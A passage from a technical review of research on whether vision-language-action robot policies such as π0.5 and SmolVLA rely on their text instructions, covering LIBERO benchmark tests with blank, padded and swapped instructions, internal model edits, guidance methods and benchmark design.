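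Two of their other arguments are weaker. They changed the object's name in π0.5's instruction and found that the final position of the robot's hand didn't differ significantly. From this and the blank-instruction results, they infer that π0.5 doesn't use the name to decide where to go. But every task in Object ends at the basket and every task in Spatial ends at the plate, so the hand would finish in the same place whether the robot fetched the right object or the wrong one. The hand's position at the first grasp would have been a much better test.

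The second argument concerns the part of π0.5 built from a pretrained vision-language model, which they call the visual pathway. They gave π0.5 a blank instruction and overwrote the values in this part with ones recorded during a successful episode. Success on Goal rose from 6% to 80%, which they interpret as evidence that vision dominates. But the recorded episode used the correct instruction, and this part of the model processes text as well as images. Overwriting its values therefore restored the missing instruction along with the visual information.

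### Restoring a goal by editing the model

Grant and colleagues also tested directly whether the policy uses its instruction. As a nonsense-prompt control, they replaced the instruction with a string of function words with exactly as many tokens. This keeps everything after the instruction in its usual position, which a blank instruction or a random sentence doesn't guarantee. On ten Goal tasks, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes with this filler and 139 of 150 with the true instruction.

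They then left the filler in place and edited the model's internal values at the positions of the instruction. When they substituted the average values recorded under the true instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 137 of 150 episodes. Adding one fixed vector at a single early layer gave 113 successes. A random vector of the same size gave 6, and an edit computed for a different task gave 2. These two controls show that the improvement depends on the content of the edit and not on a general disturbance to the model.

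Edits of this kind also worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. In X-VLA, the researchers had to edit the image positions too, because the model spreads the instruction across them. Measuring the share of attention on those positions would therefore count some of the instruction's influence as vision.

The experiment is much stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the information at the instruction's positions can determine which task π0.5 performs in Goal. It doesn't explain why the same kind of information fails to determine the object in Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement test, because the filler contained no competing task. Grant and colleagues note that they didn't try to override a competing instruction. A closer test would give π0.5 an Object scene with an instruction for the usual object, then add an edit computed for another object. The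 edit would have to come from episodes in which the robot actually fetched that other object, which the policy rarely does in that scene.

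## Extra words that leave the task unchanged

A policy may fail under a nonsense prompt because the prompt lacks the task information or because the text is unfamiliar. One way to separate these causes is to keep the whole instruction and add words irrelevant to the task. The robot still has all the information it had before, so any drop in performance must come from how the policy handles the text.

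In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eight VLA models. Two failed badly when harmless words followed a correct instruction, although both could switch tasks when the instruction changed.

### Two neutral words

The researchers appended two, eight or 32 words to each instruction in LIBERO Object. The words came from a fixed list of twenty adverbs, so an instruction might end with "place it in the basket instead presumably". They tested every version from the same 500 starting states. In a second test, they appended two words drawn at random from a list of 200, which included "penguin", "baroque" and "weekly". The last column gives the average change over three draws, in percentage points, with its 95% interval. SmolVLA-LP is SmolVLA trained further on LIBERO-Plus data.

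| Model | No added words | 2 adverbs | 8 adverbs | 32 adverbs | Change with 2 random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% | −69.1 (−72.3 to −65.6) |
| SmolVLA | 69.0% | 37.2% | 4.0% | 0.4% | −36.3 (−41.0 to −31.6) |
| π0 | 65.4% | 60.6% | 64.8% | 59.6% | −4.5 (−8.8 to −0.3) |
| π0.5 | 83.2% | 82.6% | 81.0% | 66.8% | −0.5 (−3.3 to +2.5) |
| EVO-1 | 83.6% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 84.6% | −1.0 (−4.1 to +2.1) |
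| X-VLA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% | +0.4 (−0.3 to +1.3) |
| MolmoAct2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | −0.1 (−0.5 to +0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.2 (0.0 to +0.6) |

Adding the adverbs "instead" and "otherwise" to the instructions lowered SmolVLA-LP's score by 76 points. These adverbs could hint at a different task, but the random words lowered the score almost as much. The longer instructions still fit in the model's input, since both SmolVLA models cut off text after 48 tokens and the longest instructions had 44.

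SmolVLA's failure with a blank instruction may have little to do with missing information. Grant and colleagues found that it succeeded in none of 500 Object episodes without its instruction. It does about equally badly with a complete instruction followed by 32 adverbs.

The other six models barely reacted to two words. In Object, though, a model that ignored its instructions would be just as stable.

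### Five instructions in LIBERO Goal

In Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, Ide and colleagues gave each model five kinds of text: the task's own instruction, that instruction with two adverbs added, that instruction with eight adverbs added, another task's instruction (the valid swap), and an empty string. For the valid swap, they used the instruction of the next task on the list. The swap column gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed the newly requested task.

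| Model | Own instruction | 2 adverbs added | 8 adverbs added | Valid swap | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2% | 36.0% | 1.8% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 77.6% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 68.8% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 86.4% | 4.8% |
| EVO-1 | 89.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 9.2% |
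| MolmoAct2 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 5.8% |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 4.6% |

All eight models follow instructions by the swap test, since none completed the original task after its instruction was replaced with another. SmolVLA did the newly requested task 82.8% of the time, but it completed a task only 16.0% of the time when two adverbs followed the correct instruction. It can therefore tell ten training sentences apart and still fail when extra words leave a sentence's meaning unchanged.

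X-VLA, MolmoAct2 and VLA-JEPA succeeded more than 95% of the time with eight extra words, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't disrupt them much. Missing information is therefore a good explanation for why they fail when the instruction is blank. For the SmolVLA models, the blank result can't distinguish between missing information and unfamiliar text as the cause. All eight models scored below 10% with a blank instruction, so that score alone would have hidden the difference between them.

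With a blank prompt, X-VLA scored 9.2%, close to what it would score by performing the same default task every time. SmolVLA, SmolVLA-LP and π0 each scored zero in 500 episodes, so they had no reliable default task.

Ide and colleagues didn't record what SmolVLA did when the adverbs made it fail. It might have carried out a different task, as if it had misread the request, or moved aimlessly.

### Text that LIBERO-Plus added by accident

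LIBERO-Plus, a widely used benchmark, already had irrelevant words in its instructions. Fei and colleagues built it to test how robots cope with changes such as a moved camera or different lighting. In 8,493 of its 10,030 test cases (84.7%), the instruction ended with the settings used to generate the case. A robot asked to fetch the alphabet soup might also receive "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had reported the problem and measured how much it lowered one model's performance.

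Ide and colleagues ran ten models on the benchmark with and without this text and changed nothing else. The table gives the gain from removing the text, in percentage points. The 95% intervals extend at most 2.4 points on either side of each estimate.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | +51.7 | +28.4 | +48.6 | +38.2 |
| SmolVLA | +22.3 | +17.7 | +40.8 | +18.3 |
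| π0 | +2.8 | +0.6 | +8.2 | +2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | +0.5 | +1.5 | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| EVO-1 | +3.5 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +1.7 |
| VLA-JEPA | +2.5 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | +2.4 | −0.6 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| π0.5 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| X-VLA | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT-LP | +0.2 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the SmolVLA models, a score meant to measure robustness to changes in cameras and lighting mostly measured their reaction to stray text. On Object, π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points with the settings appended and trailed it by 12.4 points without them. Most comparisons between models did not reverse, and every comparison that moved by ten points or more involved a SmolVLA model.

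Neutral words lowered success about as much as the numerical settings did. On a sample of 100 Object cases, SmolVLA-LP succeeded 62.3% of the time without the settings, 10.0% with them, and 11.3% when the researchers replaced them with the same number of neutral words.

Fei and colleagues appended no settings to the instructions they reworded, so their finding that rewording does the most damage in Goal is unaffected.

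*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different fault in LIBERO-PRO. When a test changed the instruction, the released code still gave the policy the original one, but the success predicate scored the new task. If Zhou and colleagues' near-zero scores on redesigned tasks came from this code, the policies were scored on instructions they never received. With the fault corrected, π0.5 completed 21.2% of the redesigned Goal tasks, compared with 96.4% of the originals, so the weakness is real but smaller than the published scores suggested. The fault also weakens the evidence that OpenVLA coped with reworded instructions, since it may have received the original wording. OpenVLA's high scores on Goal still show that it used the text.

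### Irrelevant sentences

Adverbs are a mild kind of clutter. People who talk to a robot might mention the weather, or some other object in the room. Pugacheva, Moskalenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, placed such remarks before or after the instruction and averaged the two results. Some had nothing to do with the task, such as "the weather is nice today". Others stated where an object was, such as "the bowl is in the basket", or gave a command that the robot couldn't carry out, such as "bite into the soft plum". These are some of the success rates:

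| Model and suite | Instruction alone | Unrelated, 3–5 words | Unrelated, 7–10 words | Impossible command | Location of an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 77.5% | 43.5% | 18.9% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| π0, Goal | 91.5% | 77.9% | 44.8% | 59.6% | 55.6% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 87.3% | 74.2% | 56.2% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| π0, Object | 97.5% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 92.5% | 85.9% |

Adding unrelated remarks of seven to ten words lowered π0's score by 47 points in the Goal suite and 13 in the Object suite. Both suites kept the complete instruction, but in Object π0 could also identify the task from the layout.

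π0 suffered much more here than in the test by Ide and colleagues, where eight adverbs cost it 12 points in Goal. The remarks were full clauses, half of them came before the instruction, and the two groups may have used different versions of π0. Pugacheva and colleagues ran only 150 trials per figure, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

Some remarks probably did harm because the robot acted on them. The success rate of LLARP, a model that moves around a simulated home as well as handling objects, fell from 98.3% to 90.8% with a short unrelated remark, but to 46.2% with a remark of similar length about where an object was. In one episode, the robot was told to find a lid and take it to the black table, and the added remark mentioned an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa, found no lid, then wandered around picking up other things.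 Unfamiliar text alone wouldn't send a robot to the sofa, so it seems to have failed to work out which words were the request.

The researchers also had a language model filter out the extra text and pass only the command to the robot. The best filters restored success to as much as 98.5% of its original level.

### Instructions as lookup keys

A policy can respond correctly to every training instruction without understanding any of them. Chen and colleagues describe this possibility by contrasting two idealised policies:

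grounded policy: π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | g(o, r(ℓ)))

lookup policy: π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)).

In the grounded policy, r(ℓ) is what the instruction refers to, such as the bowl, and g finds it in the current scene. In the lookup policy, k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to ℓ, and the robot makes the movement paired with it in training. The lookup policy therefore uses the instruction only as a label for selecting a movement.

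If the bowl and the stove are always in the same places in demonstrations of "put the bowl on the stove", both policies produce the demonstrated movement, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help distinguish them.

A lookup policy would do well on most of the tests that appear to show comprehension. In LIBERO Goal it would pass a valid swap, because the new sentence retrieves another movement that works in the same layout. Its success rate on the original task would drop sharply under gibberish, because "xxxx" retrieves an arbitrary movement or none. Lookup would also explain the default tasks that Xie and Alanwar found, since even a meaningless string has a nearest training sentence. So failure under nonsense can't show whether a policy understands its instruction or only recognises it.

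However, a policy that simply looked up the closest known instruction would still find the right task after two adverbs were added, because the original sentence would remain the closest match. SmolVLA's drop in performance therefore needs a further explanation, such as unreliable matching or movements that break down when the text is strange.

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) built prompts by averaging π0's internal values at the positions of the instruction's words during a task, then finding the tokens closest to those averages. Most of the resulting prompts were unreadable, made up largely of symbols and scraps of computer code. Prompts taken from the model's first layer gave 92% success on Object, 66% on Goal and 98% on Spatial, compared with 28%, 16% and 23% for an instruction made only of spaces. The prompts were not pure nonsense,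 since some from a deeper layer still contained words such as "black" and "cookie". Even so, gibberish is not guaranteed to be neutral, because a string that people can't read can still identify a task to the policy.

Li also showed that readable words can identify a task without their usual meaning. In Object, five tasks place the target in the centre and five in a corner. He used "pick up the cream cheese" for all the centre tasks and "pick up the alphabet soup" for all the corner tasks. π0 still fetched the original targets in 94% of episodes. Its low score with spaces shows that it needed some instruction, so "cream cheese" apparently meant "the thing in the centre". OpenVLA-OFT scored 99%, but this is weaker evidence because it does the usual Object task whatever the text.

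Real policies also adjust to what the camera shows, so they are not pure lookups. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 episodes in which π0.5 faced a changed scene or instruction, chosen to expose lookup-like failures. In 69%, it followed a familiar movement that didn't fit the request, or a mixture of such movements. It did roughly the right thing in 27% and moved incoherently in only 4%. When they moved a target by 10 cm, it followed the target in 25 of 30 episodes. But when they put a different object near the target's old place, it picked up that object in all nine trials. In one set of Goal episodes with several changes to the instruction, it did a different training task in 21 of 30, so the text affected its behaviour even though it didn't follow the instruction.

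*Seeing Is Not Reaching* traces these competing influences inside π0.5. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Text can affect the arm directly, or through the image when the model uses an object's name to locate it. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct first grasps from 29 in 200 episodes to none. Blocking the direct route raised them to 64, and task success rose from 15 episodes to 81. The same instruction was therefore both helping the robot find the object and directing the arm towards where the object used to be. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made little difference, and the robot still went for the right object in 199 of 200 episodes.

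Training on varied layouts can make the lookup inadequate. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different movements. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and in 30 of 40 after training on four. It succeeded in 35 of 40 when each training step also paired demonstrations of the same instruction from different layouts.

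## A method that raises success under blank instructions

High success on the original task is a warning sign in a nonsense-prompt control, but Zhan and colleagues count it as robustness. They treat a damaged instruction as a noisy copy of what the person wanted, and they want the policy to act as if the instruction were intact. Their method raises π0's success rate on LIBERO with blank instructions from 25.2% to 69.65%.

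The method combines Residual Affordance Steering, which amplifies the effect of the text on the robot's actions, with training on paraphrased instructions.

### How the steering works

The steering uses the same arithmetic as the classifier-free guidance in STEVE-1. The policy scores each action with and without the instruction. The score without text, s(a | o, ∅), reflects what the scene alone suggests, and the difference between the two scores is the effect of the text:

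Δ(a) = s(a | o, ℓ) − s(a | o, ∅).

The policy then adds this difference back, multiplied by a coefficient γ greater than 1 (λ + 1 in the STEVE-1 formula):

steered score = s(a | o, ∅) + γ · Δ(a).

Suppose that a robot usually picks up the bowl in a scene, and the instruction asks for the bottle instead. With γ = 1.5, the scores might be:

| | Reach for the bowl | Reach for the bottle |
|---|---|---|
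| Score without text | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score with the instruction | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Difference Δ | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Steered score | 1.7 | 1.9 |

An action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The robot reaches for the bottle 45% of the time without steering and 55% of the time with it.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to classifier-free guidance but describe their version as a way to suppress visual bias. π0 and π0.5 turn noise into movements over several rounds rather than scoring a list of actions, so this kind of guidance changes the direction of the adjustment in each round.

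Zhan and colleagues also offer a proof that steering restores the influence of language. The proof assumes that the score is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the image and one that depends only on the text. Under that assumption, "pick up the bottle" would favour the same movement wherever the bottle stood. The proof therefore supports the claim that steering amplifies the text's effect, but not the claim that this effect is correct.

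For the paraphrase training, a vision-language model rewrites each instruction in several ways, and the policy learns to produce the same demonstrated actions for all versions.

### Success with damaged instructions

The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Text | π0 | π0, steering | π0, paraphrases | π0, both | π0.5 | π0.5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.15% | 90.65% | 94.55% | 93.35% | 95.15% | 96.60% |
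| "Random" | 89.35% | 88.70% | 92.95% | 94.95% | 95.20% | 97.45% |
| 40% of words masked | 42.50% | 55.05% | 77.75% | 85.85% | 82.70% | 92.00% |
| 80% of words masked | 7.80% | 17.95% | 52.80% | 69.90% | 55.45% | 77.50% |
| Blank | 25.20% | 63.40% | 41.85% | 69.65% | 50.05% | 70.25% |
| "Do something" | 26.25% | 62.50% | 39.85% | 64.90% | 46.90% | 70.60% |

The "random" condition differs from the random sentences that Jiang and colleagues used. According to the paper's appendix, it only shuffles the words of the original instruction, so every keyword is still there. The high scores in that row mean that word order matters little for these tasks, so they aren't evidence about how agents respond to nonsense.

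Masking replaces each word with a missing-word marker at the stated probability. The ordinary π0 did worse with 80% of the words masked than with a blank instruction, although the masked text contained more information. The markers themselves must have disrupted it, much as extra adverbs disrupted SmolVLA.

Zhan and colleagues report that average success over nine kinds of text rises from 52.37% to 82.22% for π0 and from 75.90% to 86.98% for π0.5. The blank and "do something" conditions account for 31% of π0's gain and 44% of π0.5's, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on whether success in those two conditions counts as desirable.

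### Where the gain comes from

The average for "do something" combines suites with very different results. The table lists them separately for π0 with steering alone, and compares two of the blank-instruction results with those of the policy that Lian and colleagues trained only on images.

| Policy and text | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, "do something" | 29.2% | 43.4% | 30.2% | 2.2% |
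| π0 with steering, "do something" | 79.0% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| π0 with both parts, blank | 88.0% | 98.8% | 82.0% | 9.8% |
| π0.5 with steering, blank | 87.0% | 99.4% | 84.8% | 10.8% |
| Image-only policy | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

The large gains are all in the three suites where the layout mostly reveals the task. In Goal, where "do something" fits all ten tasks, steering raised π0's success rate only from 2.2% to 5.4%, below the 10% expected from always completing the same default task.

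The steering formula can't explain the gain under blank text. With a blank instruction, the two runs of the policy are the same, so Δ is zero and multiplying it by γ changes nothing. In the example above, the robot would reach for the bowl 73% of the time whatever the coefficient. Consistent with this, π0's success with blank text stayed between 63% and 66% in Zhan and colleagues' tests as they raised γ from 1.25 to 3.

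At γ = 1.05, which amplifies the effect of the text by only 5%, π0.5 averaged 84.28% success over the nine kinds of text. The ordinary model averaged 75.90%, and γ = 1.5 gave 84.43%, so almost all of the gain appeared with very little amplification.

The likely source is a difference in training. Developers who use guidance often hide the instruction in some training examples, as with STEVE-1. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents another VLA model, describes randomly replacing instructions with a special "no instruction" token. Zhan and colleagues don't say whether they did something similar, but they plot separate training curves for the models with steering, so those models were evidently trained differently. If some of their training examples had the instruction hidden, the policy practised recognising tasks from the image, which would explain why its blank-instruction scores are so close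 to the image-only policy's in all four suites.

When told to "do something", π0 completed the original task in 62.5% of episodes with steering, up from 26.25% without it. Zhan and colleagues predict the opposite in their discussion of limitations. They write that a steered policy may hesitate or stay still under this instruction, because steering suppresses the scene's usual action, and that this protects against "unsafe autopilot behaviors". The formula doesn't provide that protection, because it keeps the text-free score in the sum, so the usual action still scores highest when the text adds little.

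### Whether the policies follow instructions better

Goal is the best of the four suites for checking this. The rewordings in the last row include irrelevant remarks, roundabout descriptions of objects, and mentions of things the robot should ignore.

| Text, Goal suite only | π0 | π0, steering | π0, paraphrases | π0, both | π0.5 | π0.5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
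| 40% of words masked | 33.0% | 44.8% | 51.8% | 71.8% | 67.6% | 75.6% |
| 80% of words masked | 5.4% | 8.8% | 12.8% | 29.2% | 24.6% | 29.8% |
| Five kinds of rewording | 45.1% | 49.3% | 66.8% | 65.5% | 75.6% | 78.7% |

The results on masked instructions are the best evidence of a real improvement. With both parts of the method, π0 succeeded in 71.8% of Goal episodes when 40% of the words were missing. That is far more than the 10% it could get without any words, so it was making better use of the remaining words. π0.5 improved much less.

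Paraphrase training accounts for nearly all of π0's gain on the reworded instructions, and steering alone added about four points. The gain isn't limited to one language model's writing style. One model wrote the training paraphrases and another wrote the test versions. When a third, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote four of the five kinds of reworded instruction, π0.5 with both paraphrase training and steering averaged 70.85%, compared with 63.25% for the ordinary version.

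Neither part clearly helped with new combinations of familiar objects and goals. Zhan and colleagues removed two Goal tasks from π0.5's training, then trained it briefly on a few demonstrations of them. After ten training steps, success was 27% for the ordinary model, 17% with steering and 31% with both parts. After 1,000 steps, every version exceeded 90%. They say the ordinary model succeeded on one of the two tasks and consistently failed the other. If the tasks counted equally, that would limit its score to 50%, so it can't be true of the 91% it reached after 1,000 steps.

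These tests measure whether the robot can still do a task when its instruction is damaged, reworded or new, but none of them is a valid swap. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* provides one by independently testing Zhan and colleagues' trained model on LIBERO-PRO's changed instructions. With this model, the robot went first to the requested object in 58.8% of episodes and completed the task in 37.1%, compared with 44.6% and 29.6% for the released π0.5. The trained model therefore seems to follow new instructions somewhat better, though it still fails in most episodes.

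The comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped, or whether something else in the training did. Other results suggest that the models differed in more than their instructions. On LIBERO-Plus, paraphrase training raised π0.5's success with a moved camera from 64.8% to 86.0% but left its score on reworded language unchanged at 83.0%. It is hard to see why paraphrases would help a robot with a new camera angle.

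*CogACT2* (2026) tests the amplification step on its own by switching similar guidance on and off in the same trained model. Guidance raised success from 61.8% to 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO and from 70.7% to 74.0% in unfamiliar RoboTwin scenes. Fang and colleagues use nearly the same formula as Zhan and colleagues, but judge it by whether the robot does a different task when asked. This is a much better test of the stated aim.

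### Robustness or unrequested action

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the soup in the basket, but a noisy connection drops half the words. The person did make a request, and the scene makes one task much more likely than the others. The robot will usually help by doing that task and can't help by waiting. On this view, Zhan and colleagues are right to count success with masked words as a merit.

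Every LIBERO episode has an original task, and the scoring treats that task as what the person wanted even when the robot receives no text. No episode covers the case where the person wanted nothing, so the benchmark can reward a good guess but can't penalise an unwanted action.

Jang, Choi and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a robot should not start when its instruction is blank, "xxx" or "do something". They count any task it completes as unintended. The text might be missing because speech recognition failed, or meaningless because the microphone picked up a nearby conversation. In Goal, all six models they tested moved in every blank-instruction episode. π0.5 completed some task in 94.0% of these episodes, but the original task in only 9.0%. A low original-task score can therefore be mistaken for restraint when the robot is completing unrequested tasks in almost every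 episode.

The case for treating movement as a fault is stronger with a blank instruction, because nothing in it indicates that anyone asked for anything. With masked text, the surviving words show that there was a request and often narrow down what it was. "Do something" falls in between, as a vague request that any harmless task might satisfy. Scoring only the original task as correct makes little sense for that instruction, and treating all movement as a fault may be too strict. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots, counts declining to act as correct when an instruction is underspecified, and prefers a request for clarification where that could help.

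Jang, Choi and colleagues used their random-noise threshold to build a gate. It compares the model's first prediction with the given text to its first prediction with blank text, and holds the arm still if the two differ by no more than the threshold. For five of the six models, the gate stopped the robot in at least 96% of episodes with blank text, "do something" or "xxx", and wrongly stopped it for at most 5% of proper instructions. It worked badly for π0.5, whose success with proper instructions fell from 96.0% to 73.5%, and it failed to stop 34% of that model's "xxx" episodes. The researchers tested the gate only in Goal. In scenes where the instruction is redundant, a proper instruction may barely change the first movement, so the gate could wrongly stop the robot.

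They also trained three copies of GR00T N1.7 to hold still when 15% of the training instructions were replaced with blanks, neutral sentences or random letters. The copies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes where the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx", although their arms often drifted. With proper instructions, they still succeeded in 91.5–95.0% of episodes, about the same as a copy without this training. Training can therefore teach a policy either to stop or to do the scene's usual task when the text is missing. But the copies apparently learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, rather than requests they couldn't carry out. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, they still completed some other task in 66–70% of episodes.

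## Scenes in which only the instruction identifies the task

To run a valid swap, experimenters need a scene in which the robot could do several tasks from the same starting state, and they must judge success against the new instruction.

Several benchmarks published in 2026 work this way, and their results differ widely. π0.5 went for the newly requested object in 72% of swapped episodes on one benchmark and 31% on another. The difference is probably due in large part to the scenes it had trained in.

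### How designers make the instruction necessary

For InstructMove, Zhao and colleagues state the requirement as a formal condition. Let G be the set of goals that the robot could plausibly carry out in a scene, and g* the goal that the instruction ℓ describes. A scene is suitable if

|G| ≥ 2, g* ∈ G, and only g* matches ℓ.

If a table holds only one object, the agent can identify the target without the instruction. If there are two mugs, "pick up the mug" doesn't specify which one to pick up. Researchers choose the other objects to fit the words they want to test. To test colour and size words, for example, they put the target beside two objects of the same kind that differ from it in colour or size.

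If k tasks share a starting state and the experimenter tests each equally often, a policy that ignores language can't average more than 1/k success, because whatever it does is right for at most one of the k instructions. Hou and Zhao based LangGap on this limit. In LIBERO Goal, k = 10, which gives the 10% chance level.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how necessary language is across a whole training set. Their "scene entropy" is the uncertainty about the task that remains once you know the starting scene. With equally many demonstrations of each task, it is

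H = Σₛ (Kₛ / K) · log₂ Kₛ,

where Kₛ is the number of tasks in scene s and K is the total. Ten of the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four suites share the Goal scene, which contributes 10/40 × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. The two tasks that share a living room in Long add 0.05. The other 28 tasks add nothing, so LIBERO's total is 0.88 bits. RoboFollow groups 75 tasks into six scenes and reaches 3.78 bits.

π0.5 completed 98.8% of RoboFollow's trained spatial tasks with the proper instruction but only 6.3% with a blank one, which is good evidence that it uses the text. But when Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction, the rate fell to 42.5%. Even in scenes that require language, a policy can use each sentence as a label for a familiar movement.

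In RoboFollow and InstructMove, policies need the instruction to identify the task in training as well as in the test. LIBERO-CF and the main LangGap test add new instructions to scenes that policies have mostly seen with one task. Policies may fail these tests because their training never required them to use the instruction.

### Five instructions for the same 100 scenes

Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on InstructMove demonstrations, then tested it with five instructions in each of their 100 six-object scenes. An object counts as "reached" if the robot's hand came within a set distance of it.

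| Instruction | Object counted | Reached | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the original target | That target | 74% | 48% |
| Names another visible object | The newly named object | 72% | 53% |
| Says only "object" | Any object | 100% | 66% |
| Blank | Any object | 100% | 64% |
| Names an object that isn't there | Any object | 99% | 66% |

If the robot chose among the six objects at random, it would choose the named one about 17% of the time, so a rate of 72% after a swap is strong evidence that the name guided its choice.

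The last three instructions don't identify one correct object, so the researchers report lifts as "any object" rather than success. If they had counted every lift as a success, π0.5 would have scored 64% with a blank instruction and 48% with a proper one, and would have appeared to work better without being told what to do. The lift rates aren't directly comparable, because episodes with a named target could end as soon as the robot lifted it. The other episodes always ran for the full time, and lifting any of six objects counted.

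The three instructions also differ in how clearly the robot's response was wrong. Any object satisfies a request for an "object", but in 66 scenes the robot was asked for something absent and lifted something else.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 18 failures in a related set of scenes. In most of them the robot lifted a wrong object, and in 15 that object resembled the target in some way. For instance, the robot went for a yellow lotion bottle when asked for a "yellow lemon". The policy seems to have used part of the description without connecting it to the right object.

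The policies had more trouble with instructions that described relations between objects. In a separate test, the instruction specified one of two objects of the same kind by its position relative to a third. Four policies, including π0.5, reached the correct one in 36–51% of episodes, no better than choosing between the two at random.

### New requests in LIBERO's familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF by writing 50 new tasks for LIBERO layouts. Some tasks involve objects that were only background in training, others involve a different target, others require several steps, and others involve objects that the policy never trained on. Each policy had 50 trials per task. For both the requested task and the scene's usual task, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the target object and whether the robot completed the task.

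The table shows averages over their four suites, except in the last column, which averages Spatial, Object and Long from a separate test on standard LIBERO. In those three suites, the scene mostly reveals the task.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task | Completed usual task, blank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% | 88.8% |
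| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% | 23.5% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% on all four suites, 65.5% on these three |

Every policy touched the usual object at least twice as often as the requested one, though a policy could touch both in one episode. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement tests, in which robots mostly took the original object.

Low completion rates alone would have been weaker evidence, because many of the tasks involve objects the robot had never learned to grasp. Fang and colleagues checked whether missing skill explained the failures by removing the usual object from one set of scenes. On average, the policies then touched the requested object in 64.4% of episodes, up from 39.0%, and their completion rate rose from 20% to 40%. Removing an object also leaves fewer wrong objects to touch, but the policies evidently had some of the necessary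 skill and weren't using it while the usual object was there.

The blank-instruction test also helps with an open question about LIBERO Long, where Fei and colleagues reported a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT. In Fang and colleagues' test, the model's success rate on Long fell only from 94.5% to 85.0%, almost exactly the loss expected if it could identify only nine tasks in ten.

π0.5 did far better on InstructMove than on LIBERO-CF. InstructMove's training scenes varied the targets and the objects around them, so this fits the view that redundant instructions teach a policy to rely on the scene. The two benchmarks also differ in their robots, objects and demonstrations, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

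### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues tried to correct these failures with counterfactual action guidance. It uses the same arithmetic as the guidance in STEVE-1 but applies it to finished movements. A coefficient ω multiplies the change that the instruction makes to the movement produced from the image alone.

Suppose the image alone would send the robot's hand 10 cm to the left, towards the usual object, and the instruction reduces this to 4 cm, a change of 6 cm. With ω = 1.5, the change becomes 9 cm and the hand moves 1 cm to the left. With ω = 3, the hand moves 8 cm to the right. The calculation doesn't take into account where the requested object is, so a large ω can also carry the hand past it.

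The image-only movement can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a second policy trained without language. The second version worked better for π0.5, raising the share of episodes in which the robot touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3% and completion of the requested task from 13.2% to 21.7%. Completion of the usual task fell by much more, from 60.9% to 36.2%. For π0, completion of the usual task fell by 19 points, while completion of the requested task rose by less than one point. Much of the reduction in biased behaviour therefore came from robots that abandoned the usual task without completing the requested one.

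Another variant of π0.5 was trained with the instruction hidden in some examples, as STEVE-1 was. On the suite with background objects, this policy touched the requested object in 9.5% of episodes, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary π0.5. Training that helps a policy perform without instructions can evidently make it worse at following them.

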